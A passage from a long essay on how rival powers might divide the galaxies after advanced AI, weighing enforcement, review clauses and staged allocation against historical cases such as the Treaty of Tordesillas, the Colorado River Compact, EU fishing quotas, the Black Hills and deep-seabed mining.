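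This doesn't help the weak much. An intruder that wins 99% of its fights gains 0.99V − 0.01C per attack on average, so attacking is worthwhile unless the harm from an injury is more than 99 times the value of the prize. Equally matched AIs might well develop property rights this way, as the essay acknowledges. Humans would benefit only if excluding them would weaken the rule among the AIs, which is Assadi's argument again.

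Alexander's route doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong, because an AI that wants to obey the law will protect even a helpless owner. But it will also obey new laws, so if North's parliament votes to take South's galaxies, North's AIs may help to take them. A treaty between countries would be safe only if both trained their AIs to put it above later national laws, and each would have to check that the other had done so.

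### If nobody enforces anything

South might still keep its share without an enforcer by doing whatever North does. Jessica Taylor made this argument about humans and an AI. In Carlsmith's example, one party wants as much happiness as possible and another wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and behave differently only at the end, when they decide what to build. If this works, good values are no disadvantage in a contest.

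Copying can at best preserve the proportions that exist when the contest starts. If humanity held a millionth of all resources at that point, it could keep at most a millionth, even if a treaty had promised it a hundredth. Copying therefore supports an agreement only if each party's share roughly matches its strength.

Carlsmith doubts that every strategy can be copied. The most worrying rivals are what Carlsmith calls locusts, which value consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. A party that wants to use the galaxy for something else can't copy this without destroying what it came for. If both had been flying at 80% of light speed, the locust would reach a galaxy 5 billion light years away about 60 million years earlier. A treaty doesn't help, because the locust likes burning galaxies and has no reason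 to agree to stop.

How much this matters depends on whether burning a galaxy lets a party travel faster. If Sandberg is right that high speed takes few resources and that dust rules out going much faster, a cautious party could fly nearly as fast as the locusts and still keep most of what it owns. The commenter who put the chance of defence dominance at 80% concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

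Other handicaps don't depend on the physics of travel:

- A party may refuse to lie or steal when its rivals do both.
- The most effective strategy may involve a great deal of suffering.
- Humans have fragile bodies to protect, and a rival AI may have nothing so vulnerable.
- A party that wants its descendants to keep its values has to spend resources on this, while a rival that doesn't care can spend them on expansion.
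- People who stop to think about what they really want may lose ground to those who don't.

The commenter added that if vacuum decay is possible, a party with very few resources could destroy everything, and no amount of copying would protect the others.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require strong limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts, and he finds this frightening. He compares imposing such limits to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. A world without limits might still have some value, since locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. A ban would have to work in every colony, including those founded billions of years after the treaty, so it would probably need nightwatchmen or something very similar.

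## How earlier divisions of unknown resources fared

Governments have often divided resources they knew little about, and some of those agreements lasted for centuries. Five such divisions resemble the treaty between North and South closely enough to compare, and in each the parties fixed their shares before they knew what the shares were worth.

### A line through an unmapped ocean

Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493. In June 1494, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which split the non-Christian world between them along a north-south line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim lands west of the line and Portugal those to the east. The pope had proposed a line 270 leagues closer to Africa. Portugal had far fewer people than Spain but an excellent Atlantic fleet, and it bargained to move the line west, which later gave it Brazil.

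When Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, neither knew what it was getting. They had no map of the lands they were dividing, and Columbus insisted until he died that he had reached Asia. They couldn't locate the dividing line either. The treaty called for a joint expedition to mark it within ten months, but the ships never sailed, and navigators had no reliable way to measure longitude at sea until the 18th century.

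Spain and Portugal had divided the world into two halves, but they disputed the boundary in Asia after Spanish ships reached the Moluccas in 1521. All the world's cloves grew on these islands, in what is now Indonesia. In 1524, experts from both countries failed to agree on which half contained them. Modern measurements place them in Portugal's half. In the Treaty of Zaragoza (1529), Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, with an option to buy it back, and the two kings drew a second line east of the Moluccas.

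Both countries broke the rules where the other was weak. Spain colonised the Philippines from 1565, although they were in Portugal's half. Portuguese settlers pushed far west of the line in Brazil, which was easier between 1580 and 1640, when one king ruled both countries. In 1750 the two governments dropped the line and agreed that each would keep roughly what it occupied. But the two countries had avoided a major war over the Americas for the first century, which was the treaty's purpose.

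Other countries ignored the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him. England sent an expedition to North America in 1497, and the English, French and Dutch later founded colonies in Spain's half. The Dutch began driving Portugal out of the Moluccas in 1605. A pope had confirmed the division in 1506, but he had no means of enforcing it, and England and the Netherlands stopped recognizing papal authority once they became Protestant. Spain and Portugal had not consulted the tens of millions of people who already lived in the Americas.

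### More water than the river had

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. Western water law gives priority to whoever uses water first, so in the early 1920s the slower-growing states feared that California would take most of the river before they needed it. The seven states couldn't agree on a share for each, so Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, suggested dividing the water between two groups of states.

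The resulting 1922 agreement, still part of state law as the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado River compact*, gives each group the use of 7.5 million acre-feet a year "in perpetuity". (An acre-foot supplies two to four homes for a year.) The Upper Basin consists mainly of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and the Lower Basin mainly of Arizona, California and Nevada. The upstream states also promised not to reduce the flow at Lee Ferry, the dividing point, below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years. Any state can sue to enforce the agreement, but all seven must agree to end it.

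The negotiators of the Colorado River Compact assumed that an average of 16.4 million acre-feet flowed past Lee Ferry each year. They based this on measurements from unusually wet years at a dam about 600 miles downstream. Eugene La Rue, a government hydrologist, had used gauges upstream and estimated 15.0 million. According to Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*, La Rue wrote to Hoover and received only a thank-you note. Kuhn and Fleck (2019), in *Science be Dammed*, call it largely a myth that the negotiators did their best with limited data. A high estimate made agreement easier because the negotiators could promise everyone more water.

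In 1944 the United States promised Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year. That brought the total promised to 16.5 million, which was more than even the optimistic estimate of the river's flow. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the natural flow in this century at 21% below the average for the last one. Over the past seven years it has averaged only 10.3 million acre-feet a year.

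The two basins disagree about who should bear the loss. The table compares their positions in millions of acre-feet a year, leaving out Mexico's water and evaporation.

| Average flow at Lee Ferry | Left for the Upper Basin if 7.5 must always pass | Each basin's share if they split the flow equally |
|---|---|---|
| 15.0 (La Rue's estimate) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 13.0 (slightly above the 20-year average in 2022) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
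| 10.3 (last seven years) | 2.8 | 5.15 |

If the Lower Basin's quantity is fixed, the Upper Basin bears the whole decline in the river's flow, as South did when North held a fixed 5 billion galaxies. The Upper Basin states reply that they promised only not to *cause* the flow to fall too low, and that the climate is to blame. Their leaders also argue that the negotiators of 1922 meant to give both basins the same amount.

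The upstream states avoided fixed quantities when they divided their own half in 1948. They had been through the drought of 1931–40, whose influence on their agreement Miltenberger (2026) examines. Apart from a small fixed amount for Arizona, they divided the available water by percentage, with 51.75% going to Colorado, 23% to Utah, 14% to Wyoming and 11.25% to New Mexico. But people now disagree about what these are percentages of, as Kuhn and Fleck (2023) point out in *The Upper Colorado River Basin Compact at 75*. With a flow of 10.3 million acre-feet, Colorado's share is about 1.4 million if the Lower Basin gets its full 7.5 million, and about 2.6 million if the basins share equally.

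The states have also considered dividing the whole river by percentage. In 2025, they discussed giving the Lower Basin a fraction of the average natural flow over the previous few years, according to infonews.ca's *Arizona, Nevada and Mexico will again get less Colorado River water*. They didn't reach a deal and missed a federal deadline of February 14, 2026. The Arizona Department of Water Resources blames the Upper Basin for refusing to accept specific cuts. The Lower Basin had offered to give up 27% of Arizona's allotment, 17% of Nevada's and 10% of California's.

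In August the federal government ordered cuts of almost exactly that size, 1.25 million acre-feet a year, for 2027 and 2028. The Upper Basin faces no cuts for now (Pineda and Yu, 2026, *Federal officials announce water cuts as Colorado River supplies continue to plunge*). Nevada sued three days later. Its agreed cut is 50,000 acre-feet, but Nevada argues that the decision would let the government take 213,556, or about 71% of the state's water (Eos, 2026). Arizona joined the suit in October.

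By early December, the three downstream states had sent the government their own draft agreement. But Hager (2026) found, in *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains*, that California's farm and city water agencies still disagreed over the cuts. The seven states had no long-term deal. The two main reservoirs had reached record lows in August, when Lake Mead was 27% full and Lake Powell 21%.

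Despite this, the states have stayed peaceful. They came closest to fighting in 1934, when Arizona's governor sent the National Guard to stop work on a dam that would supply California. The Supreme Court sided with Arizona, but Congress then authorised the dam. A state that loses in Congress or the Supreme Court has no realistic chance of winning by force.

The 1922 negotiators also left out the Native American tribes along the river, whose water rights the Supreme Court had recognised in 1908. Twenty-nine tribes hold enforceable rights to as much as 2.8 million acre-feet a year, according to a 2018 study by the federal water agency and a group of tribes. That is over a quarter of the recent flow, but many tribes still lack the pipes and canals to use their water.

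### A fixed percentage of the fish

In 1983 the ten members of the European Community, which later became the European Union, divided the catch from each fish stock in their waters, such as North Sea cod, into fixed national percentages. Every year ministers set the total catch in tonnes, and each country gets its percentage. The percentages are based mainly on catches from 1973 to 1978, with extra fish for regions that depended heavily on fishing and for fleets that had lost access to distant waters. The members call this principle relative stability.

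European Community members knew how much fish they had caught in the past but couldn't predict how much there would be, so they divided future catches by percentage. A bad year reduces every country's catch in proportion, and governments can swap quotas if one wants more cod and another more herring. Changing the percentages would help one country only by taking fish from others, so the likely losers have always resisted. The European Court of Justice has upheld the system when members challenged it. Spain had one of Europe's largest fishing fleets when it joined in 1986, but it still had to accept the division earlier members had made.

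Percentages settled how to divide the fish, but the members still needed a separate way to protect the stocks. A minister who wanted more fish for the fleet at home could join the others in raising the total, which gave every country more without a dispute over shares. In 2009 the European Commission estimated that 88% of the Community's stocks were being fished too hard to give the largest catch they could sustain.

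Britain left the system at the end of 2020, taking control of its waters and ending the European court's authority over its fishing. The new trade agreement transferred to Britain a quarter of the value of the EU's catch in those waters, in stages over five and a half years. EU boats kept their access during that time, and in May 2025 the two sides extended it to 2038. Britain could threaten to close its waters, but most foreign buyers of its fish are in Europe, so the EU could threaten tariffs in return. The remaining members still use relative stability among themselves.

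Countries had already struggled to share mackerel without a common authority. In the late 2000s the fish spread into the waters of Iceland and the Faroe Islands, which are outside the EU, and both set themselves much larger quotas. Since then, the countries around the north-east Atlantic have never all agreed on a division, and in most years their combined quotas have exceeded what scientists advised.

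### The Black Hills

In 1868, after the Lakota and their allies had fought the army for two years over a trail to the Montana goldfields, the United States wanted peace on the northern plains and agreed to abandon its forts along the trail. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie, it guaranteed the Lakota the western half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. Their share was a specific place, and no later agreement could give up any of it unless three quarters of the adult men signed. The government also promised to keep settlers out, so the stronger party had to enforce the treaty against its own citizens.

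People had heard rumours of gold in the Black Hills, but nobody knew how much there was. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found some, and prospectors rushed in. The next year the government offered the Lakota $6 million for the hills, and they refused. President Grant then quietly stopped using the army to keep miners out.

By this time power had also shifted. A railway had crossed the continent in 1869, and commercial hunters were destroying the buffalo herds on which the Lakota lived. The Lakota and Cheyenne defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but they couldn't replace their food supply. Congress announced that it would send no more rations until they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress took the land by statute in February 1877.

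The Lakota needed Congress's permission to sue, which they got in 1920. They lost in 1942, and Congress let them try again in 1978. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them compensation. The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus 5% simple interest for 103 years, or about $105 million in all. Compound interest at the same rate would have made it $2.6 billion. The Court did not return the Black Hills. The tribes have refused the money because they never agreed to sell. With interest, the fund has since grown to well over $1 billion.

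### Rules for mines that did not exist

Potato-sized lumps of metal ore cover parts of the deep Pacific seabed. In the 1970s, mining companies expected to start collecting them soon for their nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed outside national waters the "common heritage of mankind", which no country could own. An International Seabed Authority would license miners and distribute part of the proceeds.

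Nobody knew what a site was worth, so the convention used a method of division that could also work for galaxies. A company had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would then keep one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the company did not know which half it would lose, it had a reason to divide the area fairly.

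Other rules limited production and obliged companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. *A Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Landry 2013), which is mostly about space law but lists the deep sea as another case, makes a general objection to common ownership. If 100 people own an oil well and must share any oil equally, a member who pays $1 million to drill profits only if the oil is worth more than $100 million. The seabed rules required fees and a share of the proceeds, which is far less than the 99% that the driller gives up in this example, so this can't be the main reason nobody mined. Metal prices had also fallen.

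In 1994, with no commercial mine in operation, governments adopted a new agreement that dropped the production limits and compulsory technology sales, delayed the Enterprise, and gave the main industrial countries enough votes on the Authority's council to block decisions. Most of those countries then joined. Developing countries had a majority at the United Nations, but without the rich countries the Authority would have had little money and few miners. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

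The arrangement is now under strain. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law for mining in international waters. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been exploring the Pacific under the Authority's contracts, applied to the United States for permission to mine there. The head of the Authority objected that no country may license such mining alone. The Authority's members ended their 2025 session without agreeing on rules for commercial mining, and around 40 governments wanted a ban or a pause. In January 2026, American regulators let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, which should shorten the process further.

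### Who kept their share

| Agreement | Kind of share | Authority above the parties | What the weaker side could still do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tordesillas and Zaragoza | Places | The pope, without an army | Portugal had a strong fleet | Outsiders ignored it from the start; the signatories dropped it in 1750 |
| Colorado River | Fixed quantities | Congress and the courts | Sue, and vote in Congress | Still in force, but in dispute |
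| European fisheries | Percentages | European court | Sue, block reform or leave | Stable among members; renegotiated with Britain |
| Fort Laramie | A place | None | Fight, until the buffalo were gone | The United States took the Black Hills after nine years |
| Deep seabed | Common ownership | An international tribunal, for members only | Outvote the rich countries | Rewritten after 12 years; the United States is acting alone |

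Divisions by percentage lasted better than divisions by fixed quantity when the total shrank. The fisheries also had a common court and annual negotiations, so comparing them with the Colorado doesn't isolate the effect of using percentages. The Upper Basin's 1948 agreement, which used percentages, is a better test because it concerns the same river under the same courts. Its members have had no comparable fight over their shares, but they have never used their full 7.5 million acre-feet, so one member's use has rarely left another short.

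The Lakota had a definite territory and a strict rule against selling it, but neither protected them once the United States was determined to take the Black Hills. A percentage of the gold would have been no safer, since the same government would have had to pay it.

Having a higher authority made a great difference. Nevada has only 1.8% of the Colorado's water, yet it can sue the federal government and expect a ruling. Such an authority protects the weak only if the strong can't leave or control it. Britain left the European court's jurisdiction, and the United States never accepted the seabed tribunal's. The Lakota had to sue the United States in its own courts, with permission from Congress, which had taken their land. If North could defy every court and defeat every army, South would be in the Lakota's position.

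Where there was no such authority, the weaker side kept roughly what it could punish the other side for taking. Portugal got a better line because it had ships. Britain got some of its fish back because it could close its waters, and the EU kept its access because it could tax British exports. The Lakota got their treaty while they could still fight a damaging war, and lost the hills when they no longer could. The theory of commitment problems predicts this pattern, so besides a legal title, South would want some lasting means of resistance, such as defences that North's future inventions couldn't overcome.

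Each of these agreements also left somebody out. The English and Dutch had ships and took what they wanted. Spain had to accept the European Community's fish quotas to join it. The tribes on the Colorado had older rights that the negotiators set aside, and their claims now make an overcommitted river even harder to share. Newcomers to a division of the galaxies, whether aliens or new kinds of AI, might be in any of these positions.

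Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they were chosen because they resemble a division of space, so they aren't a fair sample of treaties. They also differ in too many ways to separate the effect of a court from that of the weaker side's strength. A list that included the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which froze territorial claims and has held so far, might look more encouraging. The oldest of the five lasted 256 years, far less time than it would take to reach a distant galaxy. The economies around them also kept growing, so they provide little evidence about what happens when growth ends. The Colorado comes closest to that situation because its states have to share a shrinking total, but they are in a rich country that can pay farmers to use less water.

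The parties to these earlier divisions were also less unequal than humans and a superintelligence would be. In 1870 the United States had about 38 million people and the Lakota perhaps 20,000, or nearly 2,000 Americans for every Lakota. But six years later the Lakota and their allies could still wipe out five companies of American cavalry.

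## Dividing now, later or in stages

Only 15 months after Columbus's return, Spain and Portugal divided lands that neither had mapped. Governments alarmed by the pace of AI could divide the galaxies just as hastily. Will MacAskill of Forethought would rather they waited, arguing in *How to Make the Future Better* that nobody is yet wise enough to know how people should use the resources of space.

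### What waiting could improve

North and South would lose very little by waiting, since a year's delay puts only about three galaxies out of reach. In the meantime they could learn more about what they were dividing, including whether dark energy is constant and so whether there is any limit on how far a craft can travel.

Their moral views might improve too. If the European powers of 1750 had fixed the rules of property forever, those rules would almost certainly have counted slaves as property. Today's governments haven't decided whether a digital mind can own things or is itself property, and a division made now would have to assume an answer.

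Nearly everyone the division would bind has also not been born yet. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years because, according to the mortality tables of the time, most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead by then. This reasoning would no longer work if people stopped ageing, because the signatories of a treaty might still be alive after a million years but be vastly outnumbered by people who never had a say in it.

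MacAskill suggests several ways to gain time. Governments could ban large-scale use of space resources or require other countries' approval for it. The rules might take effect only when somebody needs them, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Any new space law could also include a clause that makes claims outside the solar system conditional on an international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance. Governments don't take the subject seriously, presumably because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

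But delaying the division also requires an agreement, which somebody can break. North would have the most reason to break a ban on settlement once it was far enough ahead to get away with it.

*Liberalism Forever* objects that long delays could also be oppressive. An economy growing by 3% a year would be almost 370 times larger after two centuries. A society that wanted to spend those centuries reflecting before anything changed would have to stop growth, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. The objection is weaker against a ban that covers only other galaxies, because the economy could grow for centuries without them.

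### An agreement with an end date

If governments do sign an agreement soon, MacAskill wants it to expire unless they renew it. It could last 20 years, or until AI systems have done a certain amount of computing, in case they speed up change greatly. The model is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this worked. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in satellite technology and could have built the network alone. It wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because the network needed ground stations abroad. The interim agreements of 1964 gave it about 60% of the votes and guaranteed that it would always keep more than half. Important decisions also required votes from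 some of its allies.

In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began on schedule in 1969, while the network was operating under the interim rules, and the final agreements took effect in 1973. The United States, though the strongest member, accepted a 40% cap on its vote, however much it used the system, and an American company lost its role as manager.

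It did so while it still wanted partners. After the Cold War it had less reason to support Intelsat, which also faced competition from fibre-optic cables. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The early satellites also wore out within a few years, so a bad first deal could do little lasting harm. If North held 60% of the galaxies under an interim treaty, it would have to hand over a third of its galaxies to reach 40%, and by then it might need nothing from anyone else.

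### What a review clause costs

Some deals can't wait until everyone is wiser. In Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse writes that we make such deals "early, or never", and compares them to insuring a house against lightning, which is possible only before lightning strikes. MacAskill's essay suggests one such deal, in which the United States could commit to sharing power and benefits once it had superintelligence, and China might agree in return to let it go ahead alone.

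An expiry date could make that promise nearly worthless. If the United States guaranteed China 20% of all resources for 20 years, and built superintelligence after 15, China would be protected for only five years after that. If the agreement includes a clause that lets later generations correct an unfair division, the strongest party can also use it to reopen a division that was fair.

A simple model shows how much correction would justify that risk. North and South agree to split the resources evenly and to review the split after a century. By then one of them will be dominant, and each has an equal chance of being that one. An honest review corrects mistakes and improves the outcome for both by a fraction g. But with probability q, the dominant power captures the review and takes everything.

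If both value resources at the square root of their amount, an even split with no review is worth √0.5 = 0.71 to each, and a captured review is worth only 0.5. Including the clause is worthwhile if

(1 − q)(1 + g) × 0.71 + q × 0.5 > 0.71,

or g > 0.29q/(1 − q).

| Chance that the dominant power captures the review | How much an honest review has to improve the outcome |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 10% |
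| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 264% |

Two powers with linear values would include the clause if it offered any improvement, however small, because half of everything is worth as much to them as a 50% chance of everything. This doesn't count the damage from any war that the review might cause.

The model also assumes that the treaty would hold without the clause. If North could ignore the treaty, South would lose little by agreeing to a review. The clause is most dangerous when the treaty has a reliable enforcer, because the enforcer would impose whatever division North pushed through at the review.

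Much depends on what happens if the two powers can't agree at the review. If the old shares stay in force, whoever has the better share can block every correction. If the shares lapse, the stronger power gains by refusing every offer.

The parties could avoid some of this by opening only part of the treaty to review. North and South could permanently promise each other a fifth of everything, since they can make that promise only while neither knows who will win. They could decide later which galaxies each gets, what newcomers should receive, and how owners may use their property. Reviewers could then correct a great deal but could not leave the weaker side with nothing.

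### A tenth at a time

The space plan in *AI 2040* mentions another compromise, releasing 10% of resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. If each date were ten times as far away as the one before, the tenth instalment would come after 10 billion years. By then, about 80% of the galaxies now within reach would be out of range for craft leaving from here. If the ten instalments were a century apart, they would take 900 years, and less than one part in 5 million of what is now within reach would be lost.

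Instalments could help to keep the peace in the same way as growth, because a party that cheats may lose what is still to come. Suppose the resources are divided in ten equal instalments, North and South each get half of every one, and a party that cheats gets nothing more. After the first instalment, each holds 5% of the total and expects another 45%, so North would give up 45% if it seized South's 5%. After the ninth, each holds 45% and expects only 5% more, so North could gain nine times what it would give up. From the sixth instalment on, North could gain more than it would lose.

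Even the early instalments are safe only if somebody can keep a cheat away from the remaining resources. If North can defeat everyone, it can take those resources too, and they have no owner to defend them. Both powers would also have a reason to use their first instalment to become stronger before the second, unless the treaty had already fixed how to divide the second.

One critic of *AI 2040*'s epilogue wants to open space shell by shell, starting with everything within 1,000 light years. One advantage, in the critic's view, is that people could fix faults in the process between rounds, which they couldn't do after a single grant.

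The first shell holds roughly 10 million stars out of at least 10²¹, so the plan leaves almost everything undivided at first. But these stars would matter most in a fight, because they include the Sun and every place from which anyone could launch a craft in the next thousand years. An unfair first round could therefore determine the outcome of later ones.

It would also become impossible to decide later rounds by vote. Once people had settled everything within a million light years, a message would take 2 million years to cross their territory, while settlers at the edge could reach the next shell in little more than a thousand years. Either the settlers would have to wait millions of years, or someone would have to decide without asking most people. And since probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, somebody would have to stop launches toward shells that had not opened yet.

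### Settling only the minimum

People who can't agree on shares may still agree on what to forbid. One writer who fears a hasty division lists futures that hardly anybody wants, such as rule by an immortal sadist, or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. The writer suggests drafting principles now, because negotiators in a hurry may borrow whatever text is available. The first Geneva Convention, on the treatment of wounded soldiers, began with a book by a Swiss businessman who had seen the aftermath of a battle.

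Such bans would leave the whole contest over resources open, along with the old disputes about what counts as torture.

Adding a small guaranteed share for each party would do more. Suppose again that North and South have equal chances and square-root values. A winner-takes-all contest is then worth as much to each as a guaranteed 25%, while an even split gives each 50%. If the loser is sure to get 1%, the contest is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 30%. If the loser is sure to get 10%, it is worth as much as a guaranteed 40%, which is most of the gain from replacing a winner-takes-all contest with an even split.

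Small guarantees are also easier to keep than an even split. A guarantee of 10% would make losing less terrible, but the winner would still get 80 percentage points more than the loser, so both powers would have strong reasons to race.

### Choosing institutions instead of shares

*Liberalism Forever* recommends that people choose good institutions rather than try to choose the final division. Governments would hand out clear property rights in medium-sized pieces, perhaps even to whoever arrived first, and later changes would be left to markets and elections. The paper points out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. Elections also let people correct mistakes without bloodshed, because the losers expect another chance to win.

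The paper borrows an answer to the commitment problem from Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. Suppose the poor could win a revolution today but probably not in ten years. The rich could promise to share their wealth, but the poor would expect them to stop once the danger had passed. If the rich give the poor the vote instead, the poor can keep taxing them after the threat has faded, because the vote is hard to take back.

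For North and South, this would mean giving both populations a vote in a common government before either power became dominant. South's protection would then depend on whether North could overturn that government. The American government was strong enough to break up Standard Oil, but there might be nobody strong enough to do the same to North.

New methods and materials also weakened the early leaders in oil and steel, but after technological maturity, nobody will invent a substitute for matter and energy. Trade could still move galaxies to the people who valued them most, but the first owners would keep the proceeds. *Liberalism Forever* itself accepts that if bargaining became almost free, the main question left would be who starts with what.

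Elections would also need protection from copying, or whoever could buy the most computing power could run enough copies to decide the result. The paper suggests denying the vote to AIs that only serve a particular person, and limiting the combined vote of all other AIs. North and South would have to agree on that limit, and a power with many AI citizens would have good reason to contest it. Choosing institutions first leaves the parties to fight over who votes, who counts the votes, and who commands the armed forces.

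### Space law at the end of 2026

The Outer Space Treaty, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids national appropriation of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", but doesn't define appropriation. As Sandler (2025) explains in *Governing Outer Space*, governments disagree about whether the ban covers material a miner has removed.

A 2015 American law allows citizens to own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. Supporters often compare this with fishing on the high seas, where no country owns the water but crews own their catch. Some states and legal scholars think these laws violate the treaty. Others would permit mining if miners had to share the proceeds. In the Moon Agreement of 1979, diplomats tried to extend the ban to extracted resources, but no major space power ratified the agreement.

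So far the dispute concerns very small quantities. In 2020, NASA contracted companies, including the Japanese firm ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary, to collect lunar soil and sell it to the agency. But if removing material never counts as appropriation, a company could take apart an asteroid, or eventually a star, without claiming to own it.

The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, adopt the American view of mining. They also provide for safety zones around activities on the Moon, but the treaty leaves unclear how far a country could go to keep others out. Sandler counted 59 signatories in late 2025, and Uzbekistan became the 77th on October 19, 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). A reading of the treaty can become binding custom if enough countries act on it and regard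 it as law. Sandler doubts that major powers would accept such a custom where it conflicted with their interests.

Sandler proposes regular conferences where the treaty's members would agree on what its terms mean, without having to amend the treaty or have the US Senate ratify the results. Members could correct the rules gradually without putting the whole treaty at risk. But a country that benefits from the present ambiguity could refuse to agree.

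On November 3, 2026, the United States restated its position in the White House's *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026). President Trump declared that all of outer space is "the province of all humans" and open to permanent settlement by Americans, consistent with the country's international obligations. The declaration claims no territory. It also provides no funding or instructions, according to *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (Smith, 2026).

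Scott Pace, who was executive secretary of the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that the phrase about all humans fits the Outer Space Treaty but doesn't make space a commons in the legal sense. Cowing (2026) reprinted the full text in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* and asked what the declaration does that treaties didn't do decades ago.

The text probably has almost no immediate legal effect, but rivals may pay more attention to its ambitions. It promises "American space superiority for all eternity" and predicts that whichever nation leads in space will shape humanity's future. In China, 凤凰网 reported the news under the headline *特朗普单方面宣布把太空开放给美国移民* ("Trump unilaterally declares space open to American settlers", 2026).

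### A lead in rockets

The United States may be able to settle the division without anyone else's agreement. In Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how it could use its expected 99% of launch capacity to keep rivals out of space. Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, would include interceptors in orbit. Interceptors that can hit a missile as it climbs could also hit a rocket carrying a rival's satellites or factories.

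Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers at them from the ground, or attacking launch sites. They might also fear that the interceptors would stop their nuclear missiles and leave them unable to deter an attack. That would give them a reason to act before the system was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

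Launching more rockets than everyone else would not by itself exclude them. Suppose both sides send up factories that copy themselves and double in number every year, and a rival starts with a hundredth as many as the leader. The rival will reach the leader's starting number in just under seven years, and a seven-year delay puts only about 20 galaxies out of reach.

But the leader's factories would be doubling too, so it would stay a hundred times larger until it ran short of material or sunlight. By then it might have taken the best orbits and asteroids and be strong enough to stop the rival's launches. The podcast lists other advantages of starting first, such as more practice with robots in space and more material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

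A lead like this could affect a treaty long before anyone used the lead. A power that values resources by their square root and is 95% sure of winning them all will accept no less than about 90% of them. If American leaders came to believe that they could control access to space, they would have little reason to offer China a fifth. China could still threaten a damaging war, and that threat might be worth more to China than the Outer Space Treaty.

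In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests two ways to prepare. Governments could agree on a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that makes it clearly illegal to keep whatever one seizes. Or, if the ban on appropriation is likely to collapse once space becomes valuable enough, they could work out a better way to allocate resources before that happens. Either would need American consent, which will probably be easier to get while other countries can still reach space without American permission.
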